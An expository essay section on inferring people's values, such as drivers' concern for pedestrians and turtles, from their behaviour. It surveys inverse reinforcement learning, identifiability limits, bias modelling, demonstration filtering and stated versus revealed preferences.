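The gain the driver expects at one step is subtracted at the next, so over a long drive the total changes only by $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation. The driver can't change where the drive started, so the behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002. They showed that this is the only ambiguity left in the logit model if the analyst knows the discount factor and the probabilities of what follows each action.

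The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is known in every situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can take any value in situations the demonstrator never reaches. For example, a driver who always slows down outside schools never shows what they would do if a child stepped out while they were driving at full speed. Morales and Ferreri had a mild form of this problem because their drivers were almost always cruising. They took a quarter of their samples from slow moments, since the fit would otherwise have assigned no penalty to standing still.

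Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let the reward depend on an action's outcome, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose that on a dry road, braking saves a pedestrian 99 per cent of the time and steering onto the verge 90 per cent. On ice, the figures are 30 and 60 per cent. One driver values the pedestrian's safety at 100 points. Another cares only about following the driving manual, and gives 99 points to braking and 90 to steering, whatever the outcome.

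| | Brake, dry road | Steer, dry road | Brake, ice | Steer, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the pedestrian's safety | 99 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Values following the manual | 99 | 90 | 99 | 90 |

The two drivers behave identically on dry roads. A machine that learned the manual-follower's reward from this behaviour would be as safe there as one that learned the other driver's reward, but on a frosty road it would brake and probably hit someone.

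### What economists assume

At a crossing with two possible actions, the recordings supply one yielding rate, but the model has two rewards. Economists usually fix one action's reward in every situation as an anchor and estimate the other reward relative to it. They also assume a discount factor and a distribution for the influences they can't see. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

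Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor is "far from innocuous", because a wrong one gives wrong rewards and still fits the behaviour perfectly. Some anchors are easy to defend. In a study of serial fiction they describe, readers could stop at any episode, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero. A driver near a crossing has no such neutral option, because stopping takes time and carrying on affects the pedestrian. The worked example uses a stopping cost of 2 as its anchor. If drivers also feared being hit from behind, so that the true cost was 4, the weight at a $\beta$ of 1 would be 3.06 instead of 1.06.

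*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes the general danger that, if the analyst leaves out part of the situation, the inferred reward can reflect beliefs or constraints that have nothing to do with preferences. In this case, leaving out the car behind makes the driver seem unconcerned about pedestrians. Assuming rational expectations carries a similar risk. In the speed-limit study, a different guess about expected deaths changed the implied value of a life.

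Watching people in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different probabilities determine the rewards up to a constant. Recordings from icy roads would quickly distinguish the driver who values safety from the one who follows the manual, if both knew how ice affects braking. If they didn't, the driver who values safety might also brake, like the one who follows the manual.

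Economists can also start from a known reward and infer beliefs. Rust and three co-authors assumed that professional tennis players want to win, then used the players' serves to estimate their mistaken beliefs about their chances. This method can't be used to infer how much a driver wants to spare a turtle, because that would have to be assumed at the start.

### Values and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the analyst assumes nothing about how people turn preferences into behaviour. They call this link a planner. It includes all of a person's skills, biases and lapses. If a planner $p$ turns a reward $R$ into a policy $\pi$, then

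$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The analyst sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and wants to infer the reward $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. As a result, whatever a machine does for the person, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the greatest possible loss. Watching the person in more environments resolves the ambiguity about icy roads but not this one, since a new planner can account for the new behaviour too.

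Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person cares about nothing and the planner just reproduces their behaviour. In another, the person is rewarded for doing whatever they do, and the planner maximises that reward. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form.

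Simplicity doesn't even settle whether a person likes or dislikes something. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that treats each reward as if it were its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A driver who always brakes for turtles may want to spare them and act sensibly, or may want to kill them but always pick the action that is worst for that aim. Both explanations predict braking, and the second, written as a program, is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first.

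These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, which includes all the usual ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a full account has to say how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what even counts as a bias. The conjecture seems likely, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since a tie in simplicity between a set of values and its opposite is enough to show that we can't infer a person's values by choosing the simplest account.

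Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's motives every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they fail, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine needs some too. Even weak assumptions help a lot. Drivers steer round walls, so if we assume that they don't want to hit walls, their planner can't be one that always picks the worst action. If the same planner handles turtles, a driver who brakes for turtles wants to spare them.

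But ordinary assumptions of this kind don't rule out any of the seven explanations for why the driver doesn't slow for the turtle, because each describes a familiar kind of person. To tell these drivers apart, the analyst needs much more specific knowledge, such as how often people overlook small objects at a given speed and light level.

### How far a wrong choice model misleads

Every choice model simplifies how people choose, so it matters how wrong a model can be before it gives the wrong values. Skalse and Abate test this, assuming unlimited data, by asking whether the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same best policies.

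If the logit model is exactly right and the machine acts in the same environment as the demonstrators, the remaining ambiguity is harmless because all the rewards that fit rank the policies identically. A wrong rationality parameter is also harmless, since it only multiplies the reward by a constant. In the worked example, $w - c$ is $-1.89$, $-0.94$ or $-0.47$ depending on $\beta$, and carrying on is better each time. The inferred $w$ changed so much because the cost of stopping was fixed at 2, so only the weight on the pedestrian could adjust.

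Skalse and Abate prove that, in the version of the model that treats randomness as error, a wrong $\beta$ is the only mistake that always leaves the full ranking intact. A wider range of mistakes leaves the best policy unchanged. It is enough that drivers take every action at least occasionally, and that the most common action in each situation is the one that best serves their aims. In the earlier example of a turtle on the road, nine in ten drivers want to brake if they notice it. The condition holds at noon, when 72 per cent brake, but not at dusk, when only 36 per cent do.

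Assuming that drivers never make mistakes is even riskier. Skalse and Abate show that if this assumption is wrong in any way, the analyst has no guarantee of finding the best policy.

Their most surprising result concerns mistakes about the environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about what follows an action, or about how much the person discounts the future, no guarantee keeps the error below 0.5, which they describe as very large. To see how a tiny mistake can matter so much, imagine a driver who gets 1,000 extra points whenever the brakes stop the car in time and loses 99,000 whenever they don't. If the brakes work 99 per cent of the time, the extra term for braking averages

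$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 - 0.01 \times 99{,}000 = 0,$$

and has no effect on behaviour. If they work 98 per cent of the time, it averages

$$0.98 \times 1{,}000 - 0.02 \times 99{,}000 = -1{,}000,$$

which could outweigh everything else the driver cares about.

Nobody has preferences like these, and an analyst could reasonably exclude them. The theorem concerns guarantees covering every possible reward, so it doesn't show that a small mistake about brakes will usually cause a large error. Ordinary assumptions about people help more here than against Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because limiting the size of rewards removes the extreme cases. Such assumptions also help with another of Skalse and Abate's results, that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can produce completely different rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof of this relies on people who are almost indifferent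 between everything.

Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of human irrationality and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model became more accurate, which is encouraging for algorithms that model people's biases.

### Ratios of weights

Since a moral weighting compares one party with another, a designer may need only the ratio of two weights and not their overall scale. Suppose stopping saves the pedestrian $T$ seconds and costs the driver $D$ seconds, and let $w$ now be the number of the driver's own seconds that the driver would give up to save the pedestrian one. The log-odds of yielding are then $\beta(wT - D)$. If drivers yield equally often when stopping saves 10 seconds and costs 5 as when it saves 20 and costs 9, then

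$$10w - 5 = 20w - 9,$$

so $w$ is 0.4. The rationality parameter has dropped out. So has inattention, if drivers overlook pedestrians equally often in the two situations, because it then reduces both yielding rates by the same proportion. This is the strongest case for inferring moral weightings from driving, since it needs neither the true $\beta$ nor the share of drivers who were looking.

It still needs the two situations to differ only in the stated times. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* similarly notes that estimates of what travellers would pay to save time are valid only if unobserved influences are unrelated to time and cost. Pedestrians tend to face long waits in heavy traffic, where drivers may also worry about the car behind. If that worry counts as another 2 seconds in the second situation, the equation becomes $10w - 5 = 20w - 11$, and $w$ is really 0.6.

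False beliefs can distort the ratio too. Drivers feel their own delay but have to guess the pedestrian's. If they think pedestrians wait half as long as they really do, a true weight of 0.8 will be inferred as 0.4. A machine that estimated the wait correctly and used 0.4 would be less considerate than the drivers meant to be.

The ratio at which a driver weighs a stranger's time against their own also doesn't extend to injuries. Someone who values a stranger's time at less than half their own may still accept a long delay to avoid a small chance of hurting that stranger.

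### New situations and better skills

An ambiguity that makes no difference on the recorded roads can matter when the machine can do something the drivers couldn't. Suppose a car brakes more smoothly than a person and recovers its speed sooner, so that the penalty for stopping is 1.1 instead of 2. Of the four weights on the pedestrian that came from the same 28 per cent, 0.11 and 1.06 mean the car should still carry on, while 1.53 and 1.87 mean it should stop.

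The designer then needs a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three. The first, which many methods use, is to pick any reward that fits, but this often fails in new environments. The second is to limit the worst possible loss. Here, stopping could lose up to 0.99 and carrying on up to 0.77, so a car using this rule would carry on. The third, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, is to use an average. The plain average of the four weights is 1.14, so a car using it would stop.

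An average over candidate rewards depends on how the designer weights them. Lazzati and Metelli show that the seemingly neutral choice of giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits favours some policies before any behaviour is recorded. They propose weightings that remove this bias, but these add no evidence about drivers, so the pedestrian's treatment in the example still depends on a statistical convention.

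The same problem arises when a self-driving car moves to new roads. Rawat and Rust give the example of a car whose designers infer rewards from city traffic without separating what drivers want from how city traffic behaves. The car may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside.

A reward inferred in one setting can still work in another. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a virtual four-legged ant. A policy from a method that mixed the reward with the ant's original movements failed completely, but a method designed to separate the two let the ant learn to crawl. That method's guarantee holds only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward doesn't depend on the action itself. Neither condition fits a driver who dislikes braking hard on a wet road. Economists have also estimated preferences from the control group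 of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Their accuracy is good evidence that their assumptions were close enough for that purpose, but the predictions were checked against what people did, not what they would have wanted with better information.

The hardest case is a car that sees better than the drivers it learns from. At dusk, 36 per cent of drivers in the earlier example brake for the turtle. An analyst who assumes that they all saw it will infer a reward under which braking isn't worthwhile, and a car that acts on this reward will brake for none of the turtles its cameras detect. A clone that sampled from the drivers' actions would have braked for 36 per cent of those turtles.

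## Methods for separating values from mistakes

The analyst in the dusk example would have avoided the mistake by knowing what share of drivers notice the turtle. If 36 per cent of drivers brake and only 40 per cent notice the turtle, then $0.36 / 0.40 = 90$ per cent of those who notice it brake, and a car that detects every turtle should brake too. Recordings of braking don't show how many drivers noticed the turtle. Researchers have tried to get this kind of information from psychology, other tasks, other demonstrators and experiments, and by asking people.

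Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2024) that designers often need to separate what people value from their mistakes. A video site's designers want to learn what viewers like, but their algorithm predicts clicks, and people can click mindlessly. A program that copies a radiologist's diagnoses also copies those the radiologist made when tired, although the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that algorithms should infer the mental state behind behaviour as well as predicting the behaviour itself.

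### Assuming a known bias

In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built known biases into their model of how people choose. Their program simulates people with many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases, and gives more weight to the combinations that would have produced the recorded choices. In one example, a walker ends up in a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Another branch is closer to the walker's starting point, so someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there.

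Impatience can explain why a walker skips a nearby doughnut shop to head for a café, then stops at a second doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the walker values the café meal at 10 and a doughnut at 3 when there is no delay, and a delay of $t$ minutes divides each value by $1 + t$. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 minutes away, the second is 10 minutes away and the café is 15 minutes away. At the start, the café is worth $10/16 \approx 0.63$ and the nearer doughnut is worth $3/6 = 0.5$, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 3, but the café is still 5 minutes away and is worth only $10/6 \approx 1.7$. An analyst who ignored impatience would conclude that the walker prefers doughnuts, even though the walker values the café meal more than three times as highly.

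Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same choices. Like the program, people attributed them to temptation and false beliefs, so the program's inferences are much like those people make about each other. The researchers invented the walkers, so the test can't show that either the program or the people are right about real ones.

The method does harm if it assumes the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that attributes everything to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

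Correcting for drivers' mistakes carries the same risk. Doubling the inferred weight on a stranger's time fixes the error if drivers think pedestrians wait half as long as they really do, but if drivers judge the wait correctly, it makes them look twice as considerate as they are.

### Learning the bias from several tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. Behaviour alone can't determine both a person's values and way of planning, so they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows the reward in some of the tasks. With drivers, the task with a known reward could be avoiding bricks, as in the earlier comparison with turtles.

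The test used simulated demonstrators, so the researchers knew the true rewards. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were impatient, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. Each kind came in two versions, with and without random errors. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, then inferred the rewards that best explained their moves. The researchers gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured what share of the maximum true reward it collected.

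| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Unbiased demonstrator with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Assume random errors only | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learn the planning, with some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learn the planning, starting from near-optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learn the planning, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
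| Assume near-perfect choices, with an exact planner | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning how people plan worked better on average than assuming a wrong model. But the neural network only approximates planning, and in many cases the approximation error outweighed the benefit of flexibility. For four of the five biased demonstrators without random errors, the exact planner, which ignored the bias, collected 96 to 99 per cent of the reward, while the two learning methods that worked collected 82 to 92 per cent. An analyst who identified the best square could score well on this task without understanding the demonstrator's route to it.

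The experiment also supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. The version with neither assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-optimal planning. But the rewards that the first version inferred were almost useless. A designer who chose between the two by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

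With real drivers, the weakest assumption is probably that they plan the same way in similar tasks. Drivers may look harder for bricks, which can burst a tyre, than for turtles. An analyst who assumed that drivers notice turtles as often as bricks would then overestimate how many saw the turtle, and so underestimate how much they cared about it.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Some mistakes are useful evidence about values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic, using four sets of weights that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the weights, so the merge revealed nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a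 lot.

Chan and colleagues measured what an analyst who knew the planning horizon could learn. Their measure, the log loss, can be converted into the number of equally likely sets of weights that would leave the analyst just as uncertain:

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Sets of weights still in play, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.383 | $e^{1.383} \approx 4.0$ |
| 5 | 0.824 | $e^{0.824} \approx 2.3$ |
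| 3 | 0.690 | $e^{0.690} \approx 2.0$ |

Something similar can happen on real roads. A careful driver waits at a junction for both a cyclist and a lorry. A hasty driver who pulls out in front of the cyclist but waits for the lorry reveals more than the careful driver about how they weigh other people's safety against their own, provided they saw both.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. At some strength and with enough data, all of them except a distorted view of gains and losses could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. But treating a systematic bias as random error could give a worse result than keeping the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. An analyst who treats this choice as random error will conclude that the two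 rewards are about equally good.

An approximate model of the demonstrator's bias often worked better than assuming random errors, whether the analyst knew the kind of bias but not its strength or mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and nobody has a list of real drivers' biases to choose from.

### Limited foresight

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of short-sightedness to people playing two road games. In one, 52 players steered a pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds. They gained points for progress and for finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the other, 47 players overtook cars on a three-lane highway and scored more at higher speeds.

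The values an analyst infers from a driver's behaviour depend on how far ahead the analyst assumes the driver looks. Suppose a driver dislikes hard braking as much as losing 3 seconds, and could avoid braking hard in four seconds' time by easing off now, which would lose 1 second. If the driver looks only two seconds ahead, they won't ease off. An analyst who assumes the driver has unlimited foresight will wrongly infer that they dislike hard braking less than losing 1 second.

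Kim and colleagues trained several policies on the same inferred reward, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps, $h$, and estimates the value of everything beyond. A second model then estimated which horizons fit each situation best. The predicted probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_h p(h|s)\,\pi^h(a|s),$$

where $\pi^h$ is the policy for horizon $h$ and $p(h|s)$ is the weight on that horizon.

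| How often the most probable action matched the player's | Crossing game | Highway game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 55% | 63% |
| With limited, varying foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Behavioural cloning | 69% | 79% |

Modelling players as having limited foresight improved inverse reinforcement learning, but cloning still predicted their actions best, as expected, since it trains directly on those actions. The foresight model can instead describe how a player's aims differ from their behaviour. In the crossing game, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten kinds of situation compared, although players waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them.

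That account could still be wrong. The inferred rewards correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 and 0.86, but the two methods are related and could share an error. In the highway game, the estimated change in a player's foresight near other cars varied widely between training runs. In the crossing game, players looked after their own pedestrian, so the results don't show how people weigh harm to others.

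### Estimating skill and discarding faults

People also differ in skill, and a method can estimate each person's skill along with the reward they share. Mark Beliaev and Ramtin Pedarsani proposed a method of this kind in 2025. Applied to the crossing example, it would set driver $i$'s log-odds of yielding at

$$\beta_i(w + \varepsilon_i - c),$$

where $w$ is the shared weight on the pedestrian, $\beta_i$ is how reliably this driver acts on their aims, and $\varepsilon_i$ is how far this driver's weight departs from the shared one. Erratic drivers get a low $\beta_i$ and have less influence on the estimate of $w$. Drivers who care unusually much about pedestrians get a large $\varepsilon_i$, which the method treats as a flaw to remove.

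Robot researchers often discard bad demonstrations instead. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes only the faulty parts of a demonstration. It first finds demonstrations whose actions, path or end point differ from most others. It then splits every demonstration into steps, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer, and measures how far each step lies from the typical one. When only one quantity is measured, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. The filter discards the steps with the largest distances, and the designer decides how many to discard.

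In one test, a robot arm had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. It succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts after training on all 60 demonstrations, and in 70 per cent after training on the filtered ones. Two of the researchers had acted out the faulty demonstrations, because it would have been unsafe to let untrained people make mistakes with a real robot. The results are also puzzling, because training only on the demonstrations known to be good gave 15 per cent again, while another filter that discards whole demonstrations gave 45 per cent. In four simulated tasks, which included mistakes by real beginners, filtering raised the average success rate from 65 to 73 per cent.

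In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the demonstrators' own corrections to find mistakes. When someone operating a robot fumbles a grasp and tries again, the second attempt is good evidence that the first was a mistake. People marked when each correction began in 30 demonstrations per task. A model then learned to score how well the task was going, with the score falling before a correction and rising after it. When training the robot, the researchers weighted each stretch of a demonstration according to how much the score rose. An average rise got a weight of about a half, and a rise two standard deviations below average got zero.

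In 20 attempts at each of four tasks, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for ordinary behavioural cloning. A version that scored only general progress towards the goal reached 63 per cent, so the marked corrections probably accounted for much of the gain.

### Who decides what counts as a fault?

Sojib and colleagues assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. This is reasonable for a task like putting broccoli in a drawer, but it can fail for kindness to animals on the road, which can be rare. In Ontario, most drivers drove past the fake reptiles and few stopped to help. A filter that discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of those drives would probably remove the rescuers' drives first, because stopping and getting out is much further from ordinary driving than drifting over the centre line.

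Such filters don't discard everything uncommon. Sojib and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by the left handle, 20 by the right and 20 mistakes. The first stage of their method found all the mistakes and kept both ways of lifting. But each way made up a third of the data, so the result may not apply to the rescuers, who made up 3 per cent.

This kind of filter also can't remove a fault that most people share. If most drivers yield a little less often to Black pedestrians, no single drive looks unusual, and the bias stays in the data.

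Corrections are a fairer standard in one respect, because the demonstrators themselves indicate what went wrong. Drivers do this when they brake just past a turtle or reverse to let a pedestrian cross. But people correct only what they notice and regret. A driver who hits a turtle but mistakes it for a stone won't go back, and neither will one who hit it on purpose.

Engineers can adjust a robot's filter until the robot succeeds more often. Sojib and colleagues found that discarding too few steps left mistakes in the data, while discarding too many left too little to learn from. But to adjust a filter for moral faults, someone must first decide how a good driver treats turtles. Whoever chooses the cut-off or labels the clips by hand makes that decision, and this is often the company that trains the car.

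### Changing the driver's circumstances

Kim and colleagues suggest testing their model by changing one person's foresight, for instance with time pressure. Researchers could test the other limits the same way. If a driver's concern for turtles stays the same across trials, researchers can change what the driver sees, the time available to react and the downsides of braking, and attribute any change in behaviour to those limits.

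The two drivers described at the start both carried on, although one valued a turtle at 100 seconds and the other at 4. If both see the turtle clearly and braking still delays them by 5 seconds, only the first brakes. The researchers can then shorten the delay step by step. If braking cuts the chance of a hit by 0.9, the second driver starts to brake when the delay falls below 3.6 seconds, which implies a weight of $3.6/0.9 = 4$.

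Different explanations predict different responses:

| Why the driver carried on | Clearer view from the same distance | Same view from further away | No car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the turtle | Slows | May slow | No change |
| Reacted too slowly | No change | Slows | No change |
| Feared the car behind | No change | May slow gently | Slows |
| Habit of not braking for small things | No change | No change | No change |
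| Low concern | No change | No change | No change |

Habit and low concern for animals look the same in all of the data. Asking drivers beforehand to think about animals might break the habit, but it would also tell them what the researchers hope to see.

Some changes affect more than one possible cause of a driver's behaviour. Seeing the turtle from further away gives a driver more time, but it also allows gentler braking, so a driver who cares little about the turtle might start to slow because doing so is less inconvenient. A warning sign makes drivers more alert, but it also indicates what they ought to do, as the new stripes and signs in Portland probably did. Better street lighting, as in Kalamazoo, is a clearer test of whether drivers can see. Time pressure is a less clear test because it can also change which option people prefer, as it may have done on the virtual mountain road.

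Each driver would also need many trials. If a driver brakes in half of 20 trials, the true rate could easily be from about 30 to 70 per cent. Drivers would also begin to expect turtles after seeing a few. Recordings of one owner's daily commute avoid this problem and cover noon and dusk, on clear and busy roads. But the owner may be tired or late at dusk, so the light may not be the only difference from noon.

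### Choices or written instructions

People can also tell a machine what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this with letting the machine learn from their choices. The 267 subjects first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. Then, with those choices in front of them, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had a reason to write good instructions, because the AI's choices could determine their bonus. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a subject's choices and another received the instructions. Each predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs.

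| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Instructions the subject wrote | 71% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

Choices worked slightly better than instructions, and two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions did worse mostly because people wrote them poorly, since AI-written ones did about as well as the choices. Most people were also bad at judging whether choices or instructions worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent let the more accurate agent choose for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

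Choices had the largest advantage for people whose decisions violated the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

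The subjects' choices may also contain a mistake that they would correct if someone pointed it out. The experiment couldn't detect such mistakes because its standard was what people chose later, not what they endorsed on reflection, so an AI that copied a repeated mistake would score well. The choices also affected only the subject's own money, so the experiment is weak evidence about moral choices, where people may know the rule they want to follow and fail to follow it.

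A machine given both choices and instructions as evidence needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time.

### Moral answers that change

People's answers to moral questions can be inconsistent too. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, with some pairs repeated in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People hardly ever changed their answer on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but on contested pairs they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Someone who does this 14 per cent of the time would answer the same question differently in two surveys about 24 per cent of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 \approx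 0.24$).

People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. Most of these changes were not slips of the finger, which would have affected the easy pairs as well. In the second of the two studies, people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. An analyst who asks each person only once will therefore record a firm preference where the person may have none.

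In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report that language models also failed to recover individuals' preferences about who should receive a kidney from a few sample decisions in the prompt. They had more success when they trained models on pooled data, using 30 decisions from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's next ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree's. A pooled model learns what the group tends to choose, so it can't distinguish someone who always favours the younger patient from someone who never does. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more from a few examples.

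The trained models also learned to toss a coin when people had that option instead of making a choice, but they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people tossed it. Most of the models' own tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice.

### Naming the values in advance

Designers can also list the relevant values first and let a program learn what serves each one and how much each person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward function, $R_k$, and describe a person by the weights $w_k$ in

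$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k.$$

For a driver, the values might be punctuality, comfort and the safety of animals. Giving each value its own weight makes the result much easier to inspect than one large reward function, because an owner could read the weights and object to them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply the method to simulated firefighters and simulated route choices on roads modelled on Shanghai's. Values are hard to separate in the route choices because they tend to go together. A driver who slows near a wood protects animals and also gets a more comfortable ride, so the recording doesn't show which mattered to the driver. The method also assumes that people act mainly on their values. If a driver fails to see a turtle, the method will underestimate how much that driver values animals.

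### Using statements to interpret choices

The economics paper *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) treats survey answers as evidence of what kind of person is answering, without assuming that the answers are accurate. Someone who reports a 90 per cent chance of taking a job at any wage is different from someone who reports 90 per cent at a high wage and 10 per cent at a low one, even if both exaggerate.

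Suppose researchers want to know how much dusk reduces braking for turtles. Half the drivers say they would almost certainly brake, and the other half say they probably wouldn't. The first group mostly drives at noon and the second mostly at dusk.

| | Noon | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers on the road who say they would brake | 80% | 20% |
| How often those drivers do brake | 60% | 30% |
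| How often the others brake | 10% | 5% |
| Braking rate in the recordings | 50% | 10% |
| Braking rate if both groups drove equally often | 35% | 17.5% |

The recordings seem to show that dusk reduces braking by 40 percentage points. With the same mix of drivers at both times, the difference is 17.5 points, so more than half of the apparent effect came from who was driving. The last row uses the formula

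$$\mu(x) = \sum_p \Pr(p)\,E[D \mid x, p],$$

where $p$ is a driver's set of survey answers, $x$ is the light, and $D$ is 1 if the driver brakes and 0 otherwise. The drivers who said they would brake exaggerated a great deal, but this does no harm, because the formula uses their answers only to sort them into groups.

The survey answers must capture every trait that affects both when people drive and how they treat turtles. If tired drivers travel at dusk and the survey doesn't capture their tiredness, the estimate is still wrong. Researchers also need to link each driver's answers to that driver's recordings. Méango and colleagues show that without this link, researchers can calculate only a range for the effect.

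Méango and colleagues applied the method to older Americans, who said in 2016 how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual employment by 2018 implied a smaller effect, and the estimate that combined both sources was close to that smaller figure. In this case, hypothetical bias distorted the answers more than other differences between healthy and unhealthy people distorted the employment data.

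The combined method estimates what people would do in other circumstances, which may still differ from what they would endorse. A car company could get a better idea of what owners would endorse by showing them a video of their own drive past the turtle and asking what they saw and what they wish they had done. Some would say, truthfully or not, that they never saw the turtle. The car's recording could help check this, for instance if it showed the driver moving over slightly to give the turtle room.

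## What self-driving cars trained on human driving do

Car companies use cruder methods than these to separate good driving from bad. They choose which recorded drives the software copies, reward it for results they want, test it in simulators and sometimes add fixed rules. These choices all affect how a car treats pedestrians and animals, and the company makes them, not the recorded drivers.

### Choosing whom to copy

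Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on Tesla's project to teach cars to imitate drivers, said the software would be better than the average driver "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Walter Isaacson quotes him in *Cars that learn from humans*, part of his 2023 biography of Elon Musk. Graders marked clips of human driving, and Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

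Passengers rate Uber drivers, so the five-star standard favours the people in the car. A grader would surely reject a clip of a driver steering at a turtle. But a smooth, punctual driver who passes a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could easily earn five stars.

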